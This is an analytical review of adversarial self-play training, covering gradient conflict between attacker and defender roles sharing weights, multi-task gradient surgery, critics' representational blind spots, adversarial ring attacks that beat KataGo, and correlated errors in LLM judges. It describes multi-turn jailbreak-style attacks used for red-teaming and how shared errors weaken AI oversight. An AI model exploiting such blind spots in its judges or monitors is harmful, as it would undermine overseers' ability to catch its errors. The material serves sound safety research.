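| $c$ | $g\cdot c$ | Generator's gain against old critic | Critic's gain against old generator | Change in in-game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,1)$ | 0 | $s$ | $s$ | 0 |
| $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0.6 | $1.6s$ | $1.6s$ | 0 |
| $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ | −0.6 | $0.4s$ | $0.4s$ | 0 |
| $(-1,\,0)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1.8,\,2.4)$ | −1.8 | $-0.8s$ | $7.2s$ | $-8s$ |

The game $V=\gamma_1+0.6\,\kappa_1-0.8\,\kappa_2$ has the gradients for the case $c=(-0.6,0.8)$, and because $V$ is linear, the formulas are exact. The joint step raises the first weight by $0.4s$ and the second by $0.8s$. If only the generator takes this step, $V$ rises by $0.4s$. If only the critic takes it, $V$ changes by $0.24s-0.64s=-0.4s$, which is a gain for the critic. If both take it, $V$ does not change, even though each role has improved by 0.4 of what it would have gained from its own update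 alone.

With $c=(-1,0)$, the two gradients cancel, as they did for the shared coin. When the critic's gradient is three times as long as the generator's, as in the last row, the generator gets worse even against the old critic. The role-conditioned coin network falls in between, with $g\cdot c$ exactly $-|g|^2$, so the matcher did not move.

Win rates during training are therefore poor evidence about coupling. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues report that the defender starts weak and improves steadily while the attacker's success declines. The same curves could appear with separate weights if the defender had the larger gradient. The cancellation depends on giving both gradients equal weight. For a step $s(pg+qc)$, the in-game score also changes by $s(q-p)\,g\cdot c$. Even with unequal weighting, the curve mixes this change with the ordinary progress of the two roles. To see the coupling,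 one has to save the old model and play each updated role against it.

### How strongly the roles are coupled

Sharing weights does not by itself determine how large $g\cdot c$ is. Suppose a network has two weights, $w$ and $u$, and each role outputs one number. The generator's reward increases at rate $p$ as its own output rises, and the critic's increases at rate $q$ as its own output rises. If the generator outputs $w$ and the critic outputs $w+u$, much as in the coin network, the gradients are $g=p(1,0)$ and $c=q(1,1)$, so $g\cdot c=pq$. A generator step of size $s$ then raises both outputs by $ps$.

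If the generator outputs $w+u$ and the critic $w-u$ instead, the gradients are $p(1,1)$ and $q(1,-1)$, and their inner product is zero. A generator step raises both weights by $ps$, so its own output rises by $2ps$ while the critic's stays the same. This network and the previous one can both produce any pair of outputs. This one shares more, since both roles use both weights, but neither role's step changes the other's output.

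The same question comes up whenever a network trains on one example and then handles another. A classifier of handwritten digits that trains on a picture of a 4 also becomes slightly more likely to label some 9s as 4s. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study this kind of influence in language models, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, writes out the formula. After one step of size $\eta$ on input $x$ with target $y$, the log-probabilities at another input $x'$ change by

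$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\;\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y).$$

A network computes a raw score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. $\mathcal G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores at $x$, and $\mathcal A$ converts changes in the scores at $x'$ into changes in log-probability. The middle factor $\mathcal K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the scores at the two inputs. If $\mathcal K$ is zero, training on $x$ has no first-order effect at $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of the answer, which earlier work found largely determines whether a model refuses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the same decomposition, extends it to preference training and to reinforcement learning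 methods such as GRPO.

In self-play, $x$ might be the attacker's instruction with a seed prompt, and $x'$ the defender's instruction with the finished attack. The different instructions can make $\mathcal K$ smaller, but the two inputs are often about the same subject and share many words, which tends to make it larger. There is no general rule for which effect is stronger.

Whether the roles interfere also depends on the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If it cuts steps in $u$ to a quarter, the generator's step in the $w+u$, $w-u$ network raises $w$ by $ps$ and $u$ by only $0.25ps$, so the critic's output rises by $0.75ps$. The updates therefore interfere even though the raw gradients are still perpendicular. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues extended the kernel formalism to Adam for this reason in *A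 Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). Across 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning with prompts often follows the kernel description. This suggests a kernel from the start of training can predict a good deal of what follows, at least in short supervised runs like theirs.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses these inner products to train a model that writes problems for a solver. It rewards each problem according to how well the solver's gradient on it agrees with the solver's gradient on reference problems. Normalizing the gradients, so that only their direction counts, gave better results than the plain inner product (58.3% against 56.0% on coding and 48.1% against 45.2% on mathematics, from one run of each). Both gradients belong to the solver, so these results don't measure coupling between roles, but they suggest that first-order estimates are informative for real language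 models.

### The two-forces argument

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the updates of an attacker and a defender in one network work against each other. They write the combined update as

$$\mathbb E\big[\,r\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\big],$$

where $y_A$ is the attack, $y_D$ the reply and $r$ the defender's reward. The first term, Force 1, improves the defence. The second, Force 2, improves the attacks.

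If the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive. Force 1 makes the safe reply more likely and Force 2 makes the attack less likely, so the model moves away from prompts it already handles well. La Malfa and colleagues call this self-consistency and contrast it with the discovery of stronger attacks. If the attack succeeds, Force 2 makes it more likely, while Force 1 reduces the weakness that let it through. They argue that the gradients conflict because both forces act on the same weights, and that the model settles in a "stagnant middle ground" where both roles are compromised.

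The formula is right for own-role gradients, although the paper presents it as a sum of total gradients, which would always be zero.

Much of what the argument describes would happen even if the roles didn't share weights. An attacker with its own network receives a negative reward when its attack fails, and the policy gradient makes that attack less likely. Without this update, it would keep sending prompts that don't work. A separate attacker would also reinforce a successful attack while a separate defender learned to block it. Moving away from failed attacks may well narrow the search, but separate weights would not prevent that.

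The minus sign between the forces does not show a collision either, because the two gradients are different vectors. Write $S_A$ for the gradient of the attack's log-probability and $S_D$ for that of the reply. In a single round, the defender's gradient is $rS_D$ and the attacker's is $-rS_A$, so their inner product is

$$-r^2\,(S_A\cdot S_D).$$

Since $r^2$ is never negative, the sign doesn't depend on who won. If making the attack more likely also tends to make the reply more likely, the gradients conflict whoever wins. If making one text more likely doesn't affect the likelihood of the other, the gradients don't conflict.

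The paper also expands the attacker's objective after a step for the defender alone, and finds a change of $\eta\,\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_D$. With total gradients, this is just $-\eta|\nabla J_D|^2$, so it can never be positive, although the paper discusses a case in which the two gradients align and both roles improve. With own-role gradients, and with the defender in the generator role, a step $sg$ changes the attacker's in-game reward by

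$$s\,(g\cdot c-|g|^2).$$

The attacker loses $s|g|^2$ because it now faces a better defender, which would also happen with separate weights. Only $s\,g\cdot c$ comes from a change in the attacker itself. So the argument is right that sharing could weaken the attacker in this way, but the sign and size of the effect have to be measured.

### A measurement in a 35-billion-parameter model

*Reflections and Fragments* reports such a measurement from October 2026. The experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and conversations of several turns, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over questions that each look innocent. Half of the 500 conversations started from harmful goals and half from benign prompts. For each conversation, the researchers computed the policy gradient that the training program would use for each role, then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients $g$ and $c$,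 which is $g\cdot c/(|g||c|)$. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, −1 means they are exactly opposed, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The gradients covered 1.28 billion shared weights. Unrelated vectors with that many entries are almost perpendicular. The researchers estimated that chance alone would give cosines of about ±0.0032, based on how the gradients were spread over the weights.

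| Gradients on the shared weights | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| All 500 episodes | −0.0083 |
| Malicious prompts | −0.00998 |
| Benign prompts | −0.00663 |
| Malicious prompts, with the two roles' gradients from different episodes | +0.00095 |
| Rewards removed, each role's own text made more likely | +0.059 |
| Malicious prompts, reward only for the final verdict | −0.057 |

About 66% of the episodes had a negative cosine, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated gradients. The 95% interval for malicious prompts runs from −0.0127 to −0.0073, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the result. The interval's width implies that single episodes vary by about 0.02 around the mean, well more than chance alone would produce. The roles therefore conflict more strongly in some episodes than the average suggests, and help each other in others.

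The two roles' gradients conflict, but only slightly. When they were added on the shared weights, the squared length of the sum was on average 0.9% smaller than $|g|^2+|c|^2$. This is consistent with the cosine between them, because adding two gradients of equal length reduces $|g|^2+|c|^2$ by a fraction $-\cos$. If the average gradients had the same cosine, a role that would gain $s$ from its own update alone would gain about $0.99s$ from the combined update.

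In the run without rewards, where both roles made their own text more likely, the cosine was +0.059, so attacks and replies are positively related. By the formula $-r^2(S_A\cdot S_D)$, exactly opposite rewards would change this to −0.059, and the result with only the final verdict as reward was −0.057. The algebra suggests that the rewards make the cosine negative and that most of its size comes from the similarity between the texts. *Reflections and Fragments* instead interprets the negative value as optimisation conflict and not as similarity.

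In the main measurement, a judge scored harmful progress after every turn, so different turns in one conversation had different rewards. According to the paper, this per-turn scoring partly decorrelates the two roles' updates, and it made the conflict about six times smaller than with the final verdict alone. The rewards are also not exactly zero-sum. If the attacker never makes a real threat, the two final rewards add up to −1, and both roles can fall below their baselines. The formula then has two coefficients of the same sign, and the cosine tends to be positive. This may explain some of the episodes in which the roles helped each other.

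The conflict on benign prompts is probably less meaningful. The defender receives +1 for a helpful answer, but the attacker receives −1 on every benign prompt, whatever the defender does, so the attacker's reward carries no information about how to attack better. This constant reward produced a gradient here because the baseline was an average over the whole batch. *Reflections and Fragments* elsewhere describes training with a separate baseline for each starting prompt, which would remove that gradient.

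Within the network, the conflict was strongest in one of the matrices that control how the model's memory of earlier text decays (−0.034) and almost absent in the matrices that compute attention keys (−0.0024).

For comparison, the researchers gave each role its own adapter and found a cosine of −0.00008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The cosine matches the two adapters' weights by position, although weights in the same position have no reason to correspond. Updating one adapter doesn't change the other, so even a value far from zero wouldn't have meant interference.

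### Same-episode and different-episode gradients

The $g$ and $c$ in the derivation are averages over many rounds, whereas the headline cosines compare the two roles within a single episode. If $g_i$ is the generator's gradient from round $i$ and $c_j$ the critic's from round $j$, then for independent rounds

$$\mathbb E[\,g_i\cdot c_j\,]=g\cdot c\quad(i\ne j).$$

When both gradients come from the same episode, the expectation also includes their covariance, since something like an unusual topic affects both the attack and the reply. The same-episode figure therefore describes how a step for one role affects the other on the episode that produced the step. Predicting the effect on new episodes requires pairs of gradients from different episodes.

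*Reflections and Fragments* used different-episode pairs as a control, to rule out the possibility that the model always moves in one fixed direction. The control value is slightly positive, at +0.00095. It is closer to the cross-role term than the headline figure is, because in a batch of 100 rounds, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairings of an attacker's gradient with a defender's come from the same round.

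That doesn't show that the roles help each other. The control is smaller than the chance scale and is reported without an interval, so its true value could be zero or negative. An average of cosines also weights gradients equally regardless of their length, unlike an average of inner products.

The two roles' averaged gradients can also have a large cosine even when their single-episode gradients have a tiny one, because most of a single-episode gradient is noise. If gradients for the same role from different episodes typically had a cosine of 0.002, a cross-role cosine of 0.00095 would correspond to nearly 0.5 between the averaged gradients. If the same-role cosine were 0.2, it would correspond to about 0.005. The appendix gives no same-role figure, so the cross-role term could be large or negligible.

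*Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2026), a study of image search, measured how well gradients for two objectives agree in an adapter that serves both. It compared this with how well gradients for the same objective agree with each other, and counted only the shortfall as interference. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) split up to 2,048 sampled outputs into random halves and compared the mean gradients of the two halves. Agreement grows with the number of samples if there is a real signal and stays at zero if there is only noise.

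The same paper also reports the measured effect of a step along each gradient, because a reproducible gradient can still point the wrong way. The equivalent test for self-play would be to update a shared model on the defender's gradient alone, then test its attacks against the old defender. To first order, the attacker's success would change by $s\,g\cdot c$.

### Gradient conflict in multi-task learning

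Researchers had studied such conflicts for years in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. They stress that conflict alone is harmless but becomes harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves steeply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients indicate.

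Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each conflicting gradient its component along the other:

$$g\leftarrow g-\frac{g\cdot c}{|c|^2}\,c,\qquad c\leftarrow c-\frac{g\cdot c}{|g|^2}\,g,$$

with the original gradients on the right-hand side. For $g=(1,0)$ and $c=(-0.6,0.8)$, this gives $(0.64,0.48)$ and $(0,0.8)$, which add up to $(0.64,1.28)$. The plain sum was $(0.4,0.8)$, so the new step has the same direction and is 1.6 times as long. In general, if the gradients have equal length, PCGrad multiplies the step by $1-\cos$. At a cosine of −0.01, that is a 1% larger step. Surgery changes the direction only if one gradient is longer.

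Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning. Later work questioned whether removing conflict caused such gains. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses, with ordinary regularisation, matches or beats the specialised methods, and suggested that those methods work partly as regularisation. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, observed that conflicts arise naturally in training and hardly depend on model size. Yet larger models tended to benefit more from joint training, so the amount of conflict did not predict the outcome well.

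*Recon* (2023) found that gradient surgery barely reduces how often gradients conflict and sometimes increases it. The paper proposes giving each task its own copy of the weights where conflict is greatest. In self-play, this would give each role its own copy of those weights while both roles share the rest.

When two tasks conflict, the sum of their gradients still improves the sum of their objectives, so training makes progress on something. This reassurance applies only partly to a zero-sum game, where the two roles' rewards always add up to zero and leave no common objective to improve. A conflict between the roles can therefore hold back both without any benefit elsewhere.

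Small cosines between gradients are normal when language models learn by reinforcement. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that gradients from different tasks are nearly perpendicular under GRPO and interfere much more in supervised fine-tuning. One reason is that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so any gradient direction common to all outputs in the group cancels. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) finds that models change less when they learn from their own outputs. On a mathematics task, the total weight change had length 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning.

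By contrast, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.543 between gradients for the same task in different prompt templates. This is far below 1, even though only the wording differed. It is also far larger than any cosine in the self-play measurement, but the studies differ in how much they average, so a direct comparison is unsafe.

The weighting of training examples can also matter. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines training for success within several attempts, which gives some prompts more weight than others. If the prompts with more weight interfere with the rest, success on the first attempt can fall, even though every prompt has the same goal. *Reflections and Fragments* trains on selected high-reward conversations, so the conflict in its updates may differ from the average conflict over all episodes.

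### What the small conflict can explain

Taken at face value, a cosine of −0.01 is too small to explain a stagnant model. If the two roles' gradients are equally long, the conflict reduces each step's effect on a role by only about 1%. For one role to stop improving, the other's gradient would have to be about 100 times as long. Liu and colleagues rescale each role's learning signal separately, which makes such an imbalance less likely.

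For Self-RedTeam, −0.057 may be a better guide, because its rewards depend on the outcome of a single exchange and not on turn-by-turn progress. Each step would then lose nearly 6% of its effect, which is noticeable but not a collapse. One role's gradient would have to be about 18 times as long as the other's to cancel the other role's progress. La Malfa and colleagues' attackers with their own adapters succeeded more often than Self-RedTeam's, but the two systems also train different numbers of weights, so the gap can't be attributed to gradient conflict alone.

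Results from other kinds of self-play are mixed. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where one role invents tool-use tasks and another solves them, sharing weights cut average accuracy from 47.8% to 30.4%, below the 41.7% reached with a task-writer that didn't learn. *Tool-R0* attributes this to gradient interference. But in *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026), which has similar roles, one shared adapter did better than separate adapters for both base models tested. Neither comparison isolates the cross-role term, and a role that sets suitable problems isn't simply the opponent of the role that solves them.

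The face-value reading also depends on the conflict staying the same size. Without noise or a penalty for drifting, shared training stops only where $g+c=0$. Either both gradients are zero there, so neither role can improve through a small change in its own play, or they are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result, that PCGrad on two convex losses reaches either the best solution or a point where the gradients are directly opposed. The stagnant middle ground that La Malfa and colleagues describe would have to be a point where the gradients are opposite, and the cosine would fall towards −1 as training approached it.

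The measurement could not have detected conflict building up during training, because its headline figures come from the base model playing both roles, before any self-play with shared weights. The researchers repeated it with trained adapters, projecting the adapters' gradients onto the shared weights after 65 steps, and found −0.005 on malicious prompts. That value is no sign of growing conflict, but the roles had trained on separate adapters, so nothing had pushed them towards a standstill. Whether conflict builds up in a shared network is still unknown. Finding out would require following the averaged gradients through a full run with shared weights.

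## Weaknesses the shared network cannot represent

Even if the two roles' gradients never conflicted, the critic could still miss the same faults that the generator commits, because both roles start from the same representation, the internal features that the network computes from a text. For example, a model that never learned that two common medicines are dangerous together lacks that knowledge in both roles.

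To make the argument precise, let $h(q,y)$ be the features that the network computes from a question $q$ and an answer $y$. The critic objects with probability $w(h(q,y))$, where $w$ stands for everything the network does after computing the features. Now take a sound answer $y_+$ and a flawed answer $y_-$ with the same features. Then

$$h(q,y_+)=h(q,y_-)\;\Rightarrow\;w(h(q,y_+))=w(h(q,y_-)),$$

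whatever $w$ is. No critic that works from these features can object to one answer and pass the other.

Opposed rewards don't change this. Say an external judge gives the critic +1 for objecting to a flawed answer, −1 for objecting to a sound one and 0 for staying silent, and gives the generator the opposite. If a fraction $f$ of the answers are flawed, and the critic objects to both kinds with the same probability $p$, it earns on average

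$$pf-p(1-f)=p(2f-1).$$

If one answer in ten is flawed, a critic that cannot tell the answers apart and objects with probability $p$ earns $-0.8p$ on average. The best such critic therefore never objects and earns 0, whereas a critic that could tell the answers apart would earn 0.1. The generator loses no reward when the critic never objects, so neither role can increase its reward with the features it has, and the flaw stays.

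The weakest premise is that the features are the same. In a language model, the role instruction comes before the text and affects every feature computed after it, so the critic's features for an answer differ somewhat from the generator's. Two different answers also rarely produce exactly the same features. A more realistic premise is that the features differ only slightly. If $w$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between features, then

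$$|w(h(q,y_+))-w(h(q,y_-))|\le L\,\|h(q,y_+)-h(q,y_-)\|.$$

With $L=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the critic's objection rates for the two answers differ by at most one percentage point. The critic can widen that gap only by becoming more sensitive to the small distance between the answers. In practice the limit is a matter of degree, because the critic can learn this sensitivity, though it may need many examples of the flaw.

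The argument also applies better to critics than to attackers. If an attacker happens to produce a text that works, training makes that text more likely, even if the network has no feature that represents why it worked.

### Missing, unused and unsampled

A critic may fail to mention the dangerous pair of medicines for three reasons. The model's features may not distinguish a dangerous pair from a safe one. Or the model may be able to give the right warning when asked whether the two medicines mix, but as a critic it has learned to look for other things, such as poor structure or missing references. Or perhaps no round of training ever involved both medicines.

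A critic may fail to object to a flaw because the network doesn't represent the distinction between flawed and sound answers, because the critic doesn't use that distinction, or because the flaw never came up in training. Only the first is a limit of representation. The second calls for training the critic to use what the network already computes, and the third calls for different training questions. Since the critic fails to object in all three cases, telling them apart requires tests. If a small classifier trained on the network's features and labelled examples can separate flawed answers from sound ones, the network represents the distinction and the critic isn't using it. If the critic starts to object once the training data include the flaw, the flaw was probably missing from the earlier data, although training may also have created a feature that the network lacked before.

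Training can create features because it normally changes the whole network, including the part that computes $h$. Take a critic with two weights. Let $t$ be 1 for a flawed answer and −1 for a sound one. The network computes a feature $ut$ and objects with probability $\sigma(vut)$, where $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability. If $u=0$, the feature is missing. With half the answers flawed and a judge that is always right, the critic's average reward is

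$$\tfrac12\sigma(uv)-\tfrac12\sigma(-uv)=\sigma(uv)-\tfrac12 .$$

At $u=0$, its derivative with respect to $u$ is $v/4$. Unless $v$ is also zero, training moves $u$ away from zero and the feature appears. The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero there, so a program that froze $u$ at zero and trained only $v$ would never change $v$. This is why the representability argument strictly holds only for fixed features.

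Now suppose the judge can't detect the flaw either and calls every answer sound. Objecting costs 1 in both cases, and the average reward is

$$-\tfrac12\sigma(uv)-\tfrac12\sigma(-uv)=-\tfrac12$$

for all $u$ and $v$. Nothing in the reward favours creating the feature. A critic with an adjustable threshold would simply learn to object less.

The same happens if the shared network is also the judge, because its verdicts depend on the features that don't distinguish the two answers. An external judge solves this only if its verdicts depend on whether the flaw is present. A separate model with the same gap in its knowledge would not help, but a program that looks up drug interactions in a database would.

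### One misjudgement in two roles

The piece-splitting game in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* is simple enough to follow a shared mistake through both roles. After the defender destroys one of the attacker's two sets, the pieces in the other move up a level, and the attacker wins if a piece reaches level $K$. With $n_l$ pieces on level $l$, the potential that both roles compare is

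$$\phi=\sum_{l} n_l\,2^{-(K-l)} .$$

Each piece adds to the potential $\phi$ its chance of reaching the top if the defender chose by coin toss. If $\phi<1$, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential. Otherwise the attacker can force a win, but it needs to split its pieces as evenly as possible. It can find such a split by lining up the pieces by level, using the network to determine which side of a dividing line has the higher potential, and moving the line into that side.

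Take $K=4$, with one piece on level 3 and three on level 1. The high piece is worth 8/16 and each low piece 2/16, for a total of 14/16, so the defender should win. But suppose the network's estimate for the high piece is only 3/16.

| Attacker's split | True potentials (sixteenths) | Network's estimates | Set the defender destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High piece / three low | 8 / 6 | 3 / 6 | Three low | High piece reaches the top |
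| High and one low / two low | 10 / 4 | 5 / 4 | High and one low | Defender is safe |
| High and two low / one low | 12 / 2 | 7 / 2 | High and two low | Defender is safe |

An attacker with correct values would offer the first split, which is the most even, and win a game that the defender should never lose. An attacker that shares the defender's network rates the second split as the most even, at 5 against 4. If it offers that split, the defender chooses correctly and the mistake is not penalized.

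A shared mistake can still be exposed, and in this example a smaller error would be exposed even though the larger one stays hidden. If the network had valued the high piece at 5/16, the first split would look like 5 against 6, the most even on offer, so the attacker would choose it and win.

This misjudgement is hypothetical. In the paper's self-play experiment, a defender trained with one network in both roles did markedly better than defenders trained against a scripted attacker. However, some trained defenders made the strange mistake of rating a set containing a single piece below an empty set, and did so more often on boards with more levels.

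In this game the potential is a weighted sum of piece counts, which a single layer of weights can compute exactly, so representation can't be the obstacle. Yet in the paper's experiments, two of the three learning algorithms used with such a layer still struggled on the harder settings. Defenders trained against a perfect attacker, which offers even splits, did worse against a theoretically weaker one that offers uneven splits. Defenders trained alongside a separate learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven splits, although they had never faced that scripted attacker.

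### A critic of limited size

A critic can also fail because it is too small, and a theorem about generative adversarial networks (GANs) quantifies this. In a GAN, a generator network produces samples such as images, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks have separate weights and opposed objectives. The hope is that if the discriminator can't distinguish the generator's images from real ones, the generator must have learned the full variety of real images.

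Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that this does not follow. They measure the distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ by how well the best available discriminator separates them. In its simplest form, this is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}D(x)-\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}D(x)\big|,$$

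where $\mathcal F$ is the set of discriminators and $D(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Let the discriminators have $p$ parameters, and let a generator do nothing but reproduce $m$ memorised real samples. If $m$ is at least about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, up to constants and smoothness terms, then with high probability no discriminator in the set separates the generator from the real distribution by more than $\varepsilon$.

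The proof starts from the fact that, for any fixed discriminator $D$, the average of $D$ over $m$ real samples differs from its true mean by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Discriminators with nearly equal parameters behave almost identically, so it is enough to check a finite number $N$ of them, where $\log N$ grows roughly in proportion to $p$. The probability that any of the $N$ has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, which is tiny once $m$ is well above $\log N/\varepsilon^2$.

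For a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million. That is a lot of images to memorise, but the number of distinct kinds of image may grow exponentially with the number of pixels. More real samples don't help the discriminator, because its size is the limit.

A related theorem shows that if each generator can learn to produce any single point, a mixture of about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ generators, paired with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, is an approximate equilibrium. Neither side can gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by changing. So two networks that share no weights can reach an approximate equilibrium in a zero-sum game even when the generated data is missing most of the variety in the real data.

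The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a small distance may mean either that the generator is good or that the discriminators are too weak to detect its flaws. However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that even networks with a single neuron can, as a class, tell any two different distributions apart. This is compatible with the result of Arora and colleagues, who show that the difference these networks detect can be too small to matter in training.

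The theorem has weaker implications for a critic that reads one answer at a time. Each memorised sample is real, so the problem is what the generator leaves out. A critic that sees single answers would miss this however large it is. The closest parallel in self-play is an attacker that repeats a limited range of successful attacks, though the way the roles are trained can also narrow that range.

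### What self-play missed in Go

The best-documented fault that self-play did not fix is in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, with one network choosing the moves for both sides and the rules determining who won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a separate network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

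The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

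KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where such a ring was already forming. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer, trained from scratch by self-play, reached top human level.

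| Defender | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
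| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The table's rows use different amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But retraining reliably stopped the attack it was aimed at, though training a new attacker reliably produced another that worked. Attacks also became harder to carry out. The newly trained ring attack in the table won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move.

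### Missing features or missing games?

Tseng and colleagues write that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily. The evidence is mixed on whether rings and other groups produce the same features, which would make the Go result purely a case of a missing distinction.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. The network detects the stone that closes the ring but has not learned that the ring may then be in danger. Retraining on ring positions changed the activity in those same channels, so the network seems to represent the distinction already but use it badly.

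KataGo's developer suggested that convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network might judge a group's safety by passing counts of free neighbouring points from stone to stone. That works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts could go round and be added twice. The vision transformer doesn't have to pass information between neighbours, yet it was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one, since a program that only plays opponents that reason as it does has little incentive to explore.

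Architecture still makes some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the ring attack, the estimated probability that the attack would succeed was 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players rather than from self-play, so the weakness doesn't require self-play, at least in a convolutional network. Large rings in danger are rare in human games too, so both kinds of training may simply provide too few examples.

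That shortage explains much of the weakness. The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, so the mistake would have counted against whichever side made it. But in self-play neither side had a reason to build a ring, because both rated it as safe. The same kind of mistake stayed hidden in the attacker-defender game, on a smaller scale. Once a tiny share of games began with a ring, KataGo learned to resist the original attack.

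Missing games don't fully explain the weakness, though. After nine rounds against ring attacks, the defender had encountered many examples but still lost to rings with a different arrangement of stones inside. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle. The network seems to have learned features for particular kinds of ring rather than the general principle. So missing exploration probably explains why the fault lasted so long, and narrow features explain why repairs didn't carry over to new variants. Neither finding shows that the networks could not represent the general rule.

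According to the project's training log, KataGo released its first official support for transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching self-play to them in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, according to the log, but it contains no tests against ring attacks. Given the result with the earlier vision transformer, there is little reason to assume the change alone has fixed the problem.

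### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The rules of Go determine who wins, but most language tasks have no equivalent, so developers often use another language model as the judge. This judge is less useful if it tends to miss the errors the generator makes. Suppose a generator gets 10% of its answers wrong and a judge misses 10% of errors overall. If the judge is equally likely to miss any error, 1% of the generator's answers contain an undetected error. If it misses 60% of this generator's errors, the figure is 6%. Testing the judge on errors from various other models might not reveal the difference.

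Measurements from 2025 suggest that language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

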